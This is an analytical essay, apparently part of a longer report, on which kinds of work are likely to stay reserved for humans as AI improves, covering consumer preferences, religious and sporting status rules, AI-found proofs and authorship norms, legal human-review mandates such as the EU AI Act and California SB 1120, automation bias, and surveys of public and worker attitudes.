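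### Jobs that machines could have taken already

Ozimek looks at what people have bought over many decades, which avoids the artificial conditions of an experiment. He lists jobs that he thinks technology could have eliminated long ago. But these markets don't cleanly test the preference for humans either, since a customer who chooses the human may just be choosing the better service.

Live music is his best example. Despite recordings and the player piano, the United States now has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any other time back to 1850. Bar owners who hire a bad band are not paying for the best available sound. A band does offer things a recording doesn't, such as a spectacle and a chance to shout requests. We would need a robot band to measure how much of the demand is for human performers, but a mediocre one seems unlikely to draw the same crowd for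 long.

A reader of Ozimek's essay pointed out that the number of American musicians has grown two and a half times since 1900, while the population has grown more than four and a half times. That leaves a little over half as many musicians per head, so the growth in numbers is less impressive than it looks. Ozimek concedes that recorded sound eliminated the jobs of the musicians who accompanied silent films. Audiences had come for the film, and had little reason to pay for live musicians once the film supplied its own music.

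He also mentions a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million before it was exposed as a forgery in 2008. The owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual copy. This is good evidence that buyers care about more than how a painting looks, but since the forger was human too, it is weak evidence that they value a human touch. The owner wanted a Picasso, and probably also wanted to be able to sell it as one.

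Restaurants are weaker evidence for Ozimek's argument. In 2013 Ziosk put tablets for ordering and paying on the tables of 125 Chili's restaurants, and he writes that in theory this fully automated the waiter's job. America still has 1.9 million waiters. But a tablet can't carry a plate, clear a table or notice that a guest has the wrong dish. Most of the waiter's work was never automated, so the job's survival is little evidence of what diners prefer. Ozimek adds that expensive restaurants use fewer tablets and more staff. Those staff also do more, such as advising on wine and cleaning the table between courses, and a diner could want all of that from a machine skilled enough to do it.

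In a footnote, he describes visiting a restaurant that employed two men only to open the front door and greet customers by name. Automatic doors have been around for decades, and a screen could display the name. The restaurant was presumably paying to have a person welcome its customers.

Older technology, such as self-checkouts and booking sites, mostly moved the work of cashiers and travel agents to the customer. The shopper scans and packs the goods herself, and the traveler compares the flights. Ozimek counts 3.2 million remaining cashiers and 67,500 remaining travel agents, but many of their customers may just not want to do the work themselves. An AI agent that plans a trip, books it and sorts out a canceled connection would be a much better test of whether customers want a person.

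The same ambiguity has appeared with software. In August 2026 a researcher gave Fortune (2026) two possible reasons why AI-made apps were less popular. Inexperienced people now build apps with AI, so the apps may be worse. Or customers may avoid obviously AI-generated products because they value scarcity and a human contribution. Better AI tools would fix only the first problem.

Starbucks's return to more staff can also be read both ways. Its chief executive said that "small details and hospitality drive satisfaction", but extra baristas can also shorten the wait. Of the changes he credited, the handwritten notes on cups are the best evidence that customers want a human. A printer could imitate the handwriting perfectly, but customers who knew the note was printed would have little reason to care about it. A better machine could replace the new baristas if they mainly make the line move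 faster, but replacing them would be much harder if customers come back for the note and a few words at the counter.

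## Which roles count only if a human fills them?

When a task is reserved by status, it doesn't count if the performer lacks the required standing, even if they do it perfectly. This differs from a task reserved by preference, since a customer who would rather have a human barista still gets a cup of coffee from a machine.

Matthew Hood had been serving as a Catholic priest in Detroit for three years when, in 2020, he watched a video of his infant baptism and heard the deacon say "We baptize you" instead of "I baptize you". The Vatican had just ruled that this wording made a baptism invalid. Only a baptized man can become a priest, so the archdiocese concluded that Hood had never been one, and that the Masses he had celebrated and the absolutions he had given were invalid too. Nobody had noticed anything wrong with his Masses, because he had said and done everything a priest would. He was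 baptized, confirmed and ordained within a month and went back to work.

### Sacraments and quorums

Under the Code of Canon Law, the Catholic Church's legal code, a machine cannot celebrate the Eucharist. Only a validly ordained priest can do so (canon 900), only a baptized male can be validly ordained (canon 1024), and only a human being can be baptized (canon 864). The rule on who can perform a baptism is looser. In an emergency anyone can, even a non-Christian, provided they intend what the Church intends. The baptisms Hood had performed therefore remained valid. A machine would presumably not qualify even under this looser rule, because *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, and it is hard to see how a product could have the required intention.

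Some Jewish prayers require a minyan, a quorum of ten adults. The Mishnah, a rabbinic law code from about 200 CE, lists public rites that need at least ten people. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether a golem, an artificial man created by mystical means, could be one of the ten. He recalled a story in the Talmud in which a rabbi turns such a creature back into dust. Ashkenazi reasoned that the rabbi would not have destroyed something that could complete a quorum, so a golem must not count.

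Worshippers who make up a minyan are usually unpaid. A status rule can therefore ensure that a community always needs people without creating any paid jobs.

### Robot preachers

Preaching is a less protected part of religious work, and machines already do some of it. Kodaiji, a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced a robot called Mindar in 2019 to give 25-minute sermons, according to Cosmos. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies of how worshippers respond to such preachers.

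The first study surveyed 398 people at Kodaiji who had heard either the robot Mindar or a human priest. Those who had heard Mindar found the preacher less credible and gave less money to the temple. But the visitors weren't randomly assigned, and some people go to Kodaiji specifically to see the robot. The second study randomly assigned 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to a human preacher or a humanoid robot called Pepper. The robot again seemed less credible and weakened people's commitment. In the third, 274 American Christians read a sermon online, and half were told that an AI program had written it. The half who were told this found the sermon less credible because they thought a program was less able to think or feel like a human, according to Medical Xpress' *Robot preachers, AI programs may undermine credibility of religious groups* (2023).

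That fits the researchers' starting idea. As PsyPost describes it, people see robots as mindless, so a robot can convey a religion's teachings but can't show that it believes them. Donations could also have been lower because visitors assumed that a temple with a robot was rich, or that priests who let a robot preach for them were lazy. Jackson and colleagues ran a pilot study to check both possibilities. Neither would explain why the Christians, who read their sermon at home, found it less credible.

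But the difference was small. On a five-point scale, the robots scored 3.12 for credibility and the human preachers 3.51, according to Mind Matters (2023). Mindar's audience still heard a sermon, if a less convincing one, as we would expect if humans were only preferred. Under a status rule, even a robot that scored a perfect five could not celebrate Mass. These studies are therefore evidence of what worshippers like, not of how long the rules about sacraments will last. If people came to think machines have minds, the gap in credibility might close while canon law stayed the same.

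### Sport and elected office

A race compares people, so its rules exclude non-human entrants and limit the help competitors can have. Marathons are still run by people, although cars have been faster than runners for over a century. In 2016 cycling's governing body banned the Belgian rider Femke Van den Driessche for six years after inspectors found a hidden motor in one of her bikes. When humanoid robots ran in the Beijing half-marathon in April 2025, the organizers gave them a separate lane and ranked them separately.

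A sports federation can reserve its titles for humans indefinitely. But professional athletes live on tickets, broadcasting and sponsorship, so they also depend on audiences preferring to watch humans. World championship chess has both the rule and the audience preference.

Elected office is different because voters can hand most of the governing to a machine without changing the rule that a human must hold the office. In 2024 Victor Miller tried to enter a chatbot called VIC in the election for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. The state's chief election official objected that only a qualified voter can run, so Miller ran under his own name and promised to let VIC make all the decisions. Voters could still have chosen to have the chatbot run the city, but Miller got about 3% of the vote.

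In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for the system, so a person still held the legal authority despite Diella's title.

### Credit for a proof

In mathematics, machines now do the work that used to earn people their standing. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers. AI had found the proof, and software had verified every step. It is unclear whose proof it is. Forshaw (2026) credits AI in the headline, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, and an Anthropic employee "using an AI tool" just below it.

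The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) had already asked mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship" by assigning credit and responsibility to humans and never to automated systems. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people had signed it by June. Signatories may use AI as long as they disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

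AI companies handle authorship differently. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a question Paul Erdős asked about points in a plane, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) compares this to the paper that verified the Higgs boson, which was published under the name of the ATLAS Collaboration but also listed its nearly three thousand authors at the end. When Anthropic announced a different solution to the same problem, a reader of the Computational Complexity blog noted that Claude, the company's AI model, was now an author. In February 2026, four physicists found another way around the rule by adding Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

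The usual argument against machine authors is that they can't take responsibility for the work. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools can't be authors for this reason and because they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that nobody can hold such a tool morally responsible for what it contributes.

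OpenAI replied in an August 2026 statement, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". Its staff had prepared the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. One of the people behind the Leiden Declaration complained that OpenAI was taking "all responsibility and no credit".

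Both sides have a point, because authorship has always combined credit for finding an argument with blame if it is wrong. There was no need to separate the two while people found their own proofs. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals, still requires every author to be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. If a machine produced the whole argument and people only checked it, the machine doesn't qualify because it isn't human, and it is doubtful whether the people contributed enough. One reader of Silicon Reckoner suggested listing the AI as a co-author while a human takes full responsibility, which would be more accurate but would require new rules.

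Mathematics also has an older norm that authors should understand their own proofs. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, points out that AI can now produce arguments that the person who prompted it can neither understand nor verify. That person could still sign the paper, but their signature would mean much less than it used to.

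### Credit without discovery

Authorship rules reserve far less work for humans than the rules of chess do. Only humans can be credited as authors, but a machine can make the discovery. A mathematician who relays a machine's proof only has to disclose the machine's role, while a chess player who relays an engine's moves during a game faces a ban.

Mathematicians have not kept AI out of their research. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Part of this rise may reflect more honest disclosure rather than more use.

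Prizes could also reserve a role for humans. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling the Riemann hypothesis, and under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) the money can go to "one person" or to "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs". The rules don't mention machines, and a company is a person for many legal purposes, although it has no heirs. A solution must also appear in a qualifying publication and be generally accepted by mathematicians, and at least two years must pass before the prize is awarded. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

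Software has already checked that the proof is correct, so the institute is waiting for people to understand it. Machines can help by explaining it, but people have to do the understanding themselves. If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, then mathematicians keep an important job that is, by definition, reserved for humans. The 25 Fields medalists who issued a declaration in September take roughly this view, and regard solving famous problems as a proxy for understanding (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), also wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether people or machines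 make the discoveries. Universities and funders will decide how many mathematicians can earn a living by understanding results they didn't find.

### Who can change the rules?

Some of these rules would be easy to change. The Clay Institute can rewrite its prize rules at its sole discretion, and the Association for Computing Machinery could drop the word "human" from its criteria. Silicon Reckoner, a blog that defends the Leiden Declaration, calls human-only authorship a political position rather than something that follows from the concept of an author, so mathematicians who adopted it can also abandon it.

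Religious bodies differ more in whether they will change who may fill a role. The Church of England's synod voted in 1992 to let women become priests, and the first were ordained in 1994. In 2026 Sarah Mullally became the first female Archbishop of Canterbury. Conservative Judaism has let congregations count women in the minyan since 1973. But in 1994 Pope John Paul II declared that the Catholic Church has no authority to ordain women. If a religious body believes a rule came from God, it can't simply repeal it as it could a rule of its own, and would have to be persuaded that it had misunderstood.

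These changes are only a partial guide to what will happen with machines. Women who wanted to be priests could argue that they already met the role's requirements and that the rule wrongly excluded some humans from a human role. They also campaigned for decades to be admitted. Anyone arguing for robot priests would have to show that priests never needed to be human, which would require a much larger change in belief.

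Money may be a better guide in sport. The Olympics used to exclude professionals, which was also a status rule, because a professional's race didn't count even if it was identical to an amateur's. In 1986 the International Olympic Committee began letting each sport's federation decide whether to admit professionals, and in 1992 American professional basketball stars won gold medals. Spectators wanted to see the best players. If they came to prefer robots, they could loosen the rule against machines too, but so far they prefer people, as they do in chess.

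A rule that reserves a role for humans also has more force when people need the body that makes it. A chess player can't become world champion without the chess federation, and a Catholic who wants absolution has to go to a priest. Journals can refuse to list a machine as an author, but they can withhold little else, because a company can publish a computer-checked proof on its own website and mathematicians will believe it.

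### Work around the protected act

A rule that reserves a role for humans may cover very little work, even if the rule never changes. A sprinter's race lasts about ten seconds, but coaches, dietitians and video analysts spend years helping her prepare for it, and no rule requires them to be human. A legislator has to cast her own vote, but software could write her speeches, summarize the bills and answer her mail.

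Clergy could also hand over much of their work to AI. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV urged the priests of Rome not to prepare their homilies with AI, saying that it cannot share faith. But this was advice, and a Mass with an AI-written homily is still valid.

Suppose ten priests each work 50 hours a week and spend 10 of those hours on sacraments. If machines took over everything else, and parishioners accepted that, 100 hours of sacraments would remain, enough work for two priests. The diocese would probably need more than two, because many parishes want their Mass on Sunday morning and some of the sick would still ask for a visit from a priest.

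## What does the law require humans to do?

Some laws that reserve work for humans bar machines from a role altogether. Others only require a person to make the final decision, or to be available to reconsider a machine's decision on request. A few set the number of people who must be present. These requirements preserve very different amounts of human work, and a law that sounds strict may preserve little.

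### Roles closed to machines

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, including therapy offered through AI on the internet. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or engage in any "therapeutic communication", which includes reassuring someone in distress. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

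AI can still schedule appointments, handle billing and keep the therapist's notes. It can also draft a treatment plan, provided the therapist reviews and approves it. The act therefore protects some parts of her job much better than others. Software doesn't shorten her conversations with clients, but a plan that once took her an hour to write may take two minutes to approve.

The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. So people in Illinois can probably keep confiding in a general-purpose chatbot, as long as its maker doesn't present it as a therapist. The ban keeps machines out of the profession but doesn't require anyone to see a human therapist.

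Courts have much older rules. US federal law requires jurors to be citizens aged 18 or over, and the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure set the normal size of a jury at 12 "persons". All 12 have to sit through the whole trial, so a trial of five six-hour days takes 360 hours of jurors' time. Better software for the lawyers would reduce that only by shortening the trial.

Judges have more room to delegate. The preamble to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, allows tools that support judges but reserves the final decision for a human. The preamble guides how courts interpret the act but creates no duties itself. Even if it did, a judge could comply while leaving everything except the final decision to software.

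### Decisions that need a human

When a doctor asks a health insurer to cover a treatment, the insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120 reserves that decision for humans. Since January 2025, AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, a licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

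The ban doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer could plausibly let software approve the easy requests and send only the doubtful ones to a physician. The rules for health plans set a maximum time for a decision, normally five business days, or 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat, but no minimum time for the physician's review.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers many more decisions but requires less. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand that a human step in.

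The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could employ someone to approve whatever the software recommends. European courts have partly closed it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled against Uber, which had cut off drivers after software flagged them for fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

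Article 22 remains in force but may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving away from the general ban as part of a package of amendments to digital law. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

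A right to request human review creates far less work than a duty to review every case, because few people ask. American insurers denied over 49 million claims in 2021, and patients appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). If people demanded human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR at that rate, a company making a million automated decisions a year would have to review fewer than 2,000 of them.

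### Systems that people must be able to stop

Article 14 of the AI Act requires even less in most cases. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it, but nobody has to approve each output.

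Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, is an exception. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies that want to put off complying with Article 14 therefore have a reason to launch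 before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

### Fixed crews

US aviation rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Unlike a rule that a human must make a certain decision, this sets a minimum for how much time people must spend. A three-hour flight takes at least six hours of pilots' time, even if the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

Regulators have allowed smaller cockpit crews before. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely with just two pilots, and the flight engineer's job has since almost disappeared. Manufacturers have recently explored leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as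 the current arrangement, so two pilots remain the rule.

### Signatures and hours

Most rules about decisions specify who signs, but not how long that person must spend on the file. A reviewer who reads files for 7.5 hours a day can handle 5 if each takes 90 minutes, or 150 if each takes 3 minutes.

The number of reviewers that an organization needs is

reviewers = N × s × m / 450,

where N is the number of cases a day, s is the share that a human must see, and m is the minutes spent on each. Take an insurer that receives 600 requests a day. If software approves 450 of them, s is 0.25 and physicians see the other 150. At 90 minutes each, the insurer needs 30 physicians. At three minutes each, it needs one.

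In both cases a human makes every decision that the law reserves for humans. A count of tasks would show no automation of denials, even though the hours of human work had fallen by 97%. This is another reason to be careful with the human-only share, f, which can stay the same when measured by counting tasks even if the amount of human work falls to almost nothing.

AI can reduce both s and m, but it may also raise N. If doctors used AI to write their requests and sent in 30 times as many, the insurer would need 30 physicians again, even at three minutes per request. A mandate can therefore support many jobs when demand for the decision grows quickly, but it doesn't guarantee them.

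A physician may be able to reach a sound judgment in a three-minute review if software has already found the relevant test results and laid out the arguments on both sides, but it would take evidence from actual reviews to show whether physicians do.

### Do reviewers use their judgment?

In the worst documented case, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with the 450,000 hours it would have taken at 90 minutes per file. Software flagged tests that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap tests.

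Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so SB 1120 seems to forbid this method in California today. But a regulator would have to find out how long the reviews took, and would find it much harder to challenge a physician who spent three minutes on each file.

Reviewers can also defer to a machine when they're trying to do the job properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

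This tendency, known as automation bias, may get worse as machines improve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people come to trust accurate systems and so become less likely to notice failures. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but that seems a weak remedy for someone with 150 files to get through, most of which the machine has judged correctly.

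Other evidence is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff saw a risk score for each call. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some cases. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to disagree.

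The hotline workers had their own information and the authority to overrule the software, while the doctors signing batches at Cigna effectively had neither. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise says good oversight depends on training, authority and the wisdom to question an algorithm. Green (2022) is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make flawed software look legitimate.

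Airport security systems test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they watch. An insurer's regulator could test reviewers in a similar way with deliberately bad recommendations. It could also cap the number of files per reviewer, which would protect more jobs than requiring reviewers to sign.

### Fewer readings per mammogram

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that human workload can fall substantially without worse results. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial split about 106,000 women evenly between this standard screening and AI-supported screening, in which AI sorted the mammograms by risk so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk.

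Mammography screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms, according to Gommers and colleagues in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026). Cancers that were found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer (January 2026).

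A hundred mammograms normally need 200 readings, so a 44% cut leaves 112. Every mammogram still has at least one human reader. A law requiring one radiologist to read each mammogram would therefore have allowed almost all of this reduction, but a law requiring two would have prevented it. The workload could fall further if AI made each reading faster, which a count of readings doesn't capture.

These results are consistent with the experiment on automation bias, because Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions, whereas the AI in Sweden was usually right. Deferring to a good system produces good results on average. But the radiologist then contributes less, and as the system improves, her reading becomes harder to justify on medical grounds.

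### What loosens mandates

Cost helped to delay Article 14. According to the EU's regulation, late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months but did not repeal them. The wider package, which includes the proposal on Article 22, is meant to save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Industry still considers the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

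Companies that lose a market have a reason to lobby. After Illinois passed its ban, people there who tried to download Ash, a mental health chatbot, saw a message urging them to email their legislators, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. Ash's maker argued that the law had banned Ash but not the unregulated chatbots that worried legislators. The act's exemptions give this complaint some merit.

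Lobbyists can also seek federal laws that override state ones. A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Illinois's act might survive such a bill because it regulates how therapists use AI and who may offer therapy. The broader dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state laws since December 2025.

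A strict rule is harder to defend when rival jurisdictions have looser ones. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 widens the range of significant decisions that can be made without a human, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. About five months after the British act became law, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22. The British act may not have influenced the proposal, but companies in the EU can now point to a looser version of the same rule in Britain.

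Evidence about machines' performance can also loosen a rule, at least for a trial. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews certain routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software can act without them. Doctronic had reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99% of 500 urgent-care cases. The pilot went ahead on this evidence, although the figures were the company's own and agreeing with doctors is a lower standard than getting better results.

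### What tightens them

Accidents and scandals, by contrast, push legislators to restrict automation. Illinois legislators acted at least partly because of news stories about therapy chatbots giving inaccurate or harmful advice, according to *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025). Such stories can't show whether chatbots do more harm than human therapists, who also make mistakes, or than no therapy at all, but legislators rarely wait for that comparison.

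Professional bodies often provide the expertise behind a mandate and also campaign for it. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored SB 1120. In Illinois, a social workers' association called the new act a win for "both public protection and professional integrity" in a statement published by the state's licensing department (IDFPR, 2025).

The Illinois act's stated purpose is to protect clients. But Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a description of the law that adds a second aim, "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". If chatbots became better than human therapists, there would be less reason to protect clients from them but more reason to protect therapists' jobs.

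Voters were also behind SB 1120. Insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in 2024. West Hawaii Today connects the law with public anger at insurance companies and a feeling that their decisions lacked human empathy. The law addresses only part of that complaint, because insurers can still deny as many claims as before, provided that a qualified person makes each decision.

That may help explain why the bill, according to the California State Senate, had no opposition when it moved on to the Assembly. An insurer that can automate approvals and shorten reviews gives up little by keeping a physician for the denials. The two-pilot rule costs an airline a second salary on every flight, so airlines have far more to gain from ending it. The mandates that preserve the most work are likely to face the strongest opposition.

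## How much of today's work is reserved?

Estimates of how much American work is reserved for humans range from about 1% to nearly 40%, largely because some count people and others count occupations, tasks or dollars. Nobody has measured the human-only share, f, directly.

### Sectors

Imas writes that education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services together employ nearly 50 million people in the US. He takes this as some evidence that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy after AGI. He doesn't list the occupations included, but since he counts whole sectors, the total presumably includes hospital billing clerks and hotel dishwashers, whom customers rarely meet.

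Trammell considers a much smaller sector. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, slightly less than mining, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Since labor receives about 60% of national income, that is about 1% of all pay. This is also an imprecise measure of reserved work. The official category includes casinos, golf courses and gyms, where many of the staff sell tickets or mow grass, but excludes priests and judges.

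The economists Imas and Trammell differ mainly over people like nurses and teachers, whose work only Imas counts as reserved. Trammell says this work still needs a lot of labor mainly because human minds and hands have been far more capable than anything we could build. If he is right, most of Imas's 50 million people do work that machines can't do yet, rather than work reserved for humans.

### What the public objects to

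Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations for *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper. According to Downes, Cranefield and Wu's *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026), each participant read official descriptions of ten occupations and said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist workers with their core tasks or fully automate those tasks. The participant then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed humans at a much lower cost. A majority supported automation for 30% of the occupations with current AI and for 58% with the better, cheaper AI.

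Participants also rated statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Friis and Riley averaged seven such ratings into a moral repugnance score from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, administrative law judges 5.62 and athletes 5.52, while file clerks scored 2.17, according to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper. An occupation counted as morally off-limits if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average score was above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met this standard.

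The 12% figure depends partly on the size of the survey. The 23,570 ratings average only about 25 per occupation. If people's scores for an occupation have a standard deviation of 1.75 points, the occupation needs an average score of about 4.7 to count as off-limits with 25 ratings, but only about 4.2 with 400. A larger survey would probably classify more than 12% of occupations as off-limits, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

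A looser standard gives a much higher figure. About 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation even when participants imagined superior AI. These include bakers and nuclear reactor operators, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on the study. Some participants who wanted a human running the reactor may not have believed that the AI would be better.

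Both percentages are shares of occupations, not jobs, so the 3.2 million cashiers in the US count the same as the 56,800 sales engineers, by Ozimek's figures. The answers were also hypothetical, and nobody had to consider losing their own job, as Riley points out. A parent could find automated childcare repugnant and still use it if it were a tenth of the price. Friis and Riley's results are probably a better guide to which laws people would support than to what they would buy.

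### What workers say

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. They said how much they would want AI to do each task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. One participant in that sector wanted AI to make the work less tedious but added, "No content creation".

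The other 53.9% of tasks averaged 3 or less, but a 3 meant that workers "moderately" wanted AI to take over. Only 6.2% of tasks averaged 2 ("slightly") or less. The share of tasks that workers want to keep could therefore be 54% or 6%, depending on which cutoff we use.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much they would need to collaborate with AI for each task to be done effectively. Only editors mostly called the collaboration "essential". But a person who is needed for effectiveness may stop being needed when AI improves. Most of the worries that workers expressed in recorded interviews were also about AI's effectiveness or their own jobs. Of the 28% who were negative about using AI, 45% didn't trust its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared being replaced. Only 16.3% said that AI lacked human qualities, less than 5% of everyone in the survey.

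A worker's wish to keep a task doesn't reserve it. An editor may love editing, but she can still lose the work if her publisher and readers don't care who does it.

For its 2025 report *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*, SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, asked 20,262 workers to imagine a technology that could do their whole job and say whether real-world barriers would still prevent the job from being automated. SHRM estimated that 63.3% of jobs had such a barrier. Legal or regulatory requirements affected 41.5% of those jobs, or about 26% of all jobs. SHRM also counted cheaper human labor as a barrier, although low cost doesn't reserve a task for humans.

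A second survey, of 14,245 workers, found barriers in 60.4% of jobs (SHRM 2026). Clients' preference for a person was a barrier in 62.7% of those jobs, or about 38% of all jobs, which is more than Imas's 50 million.

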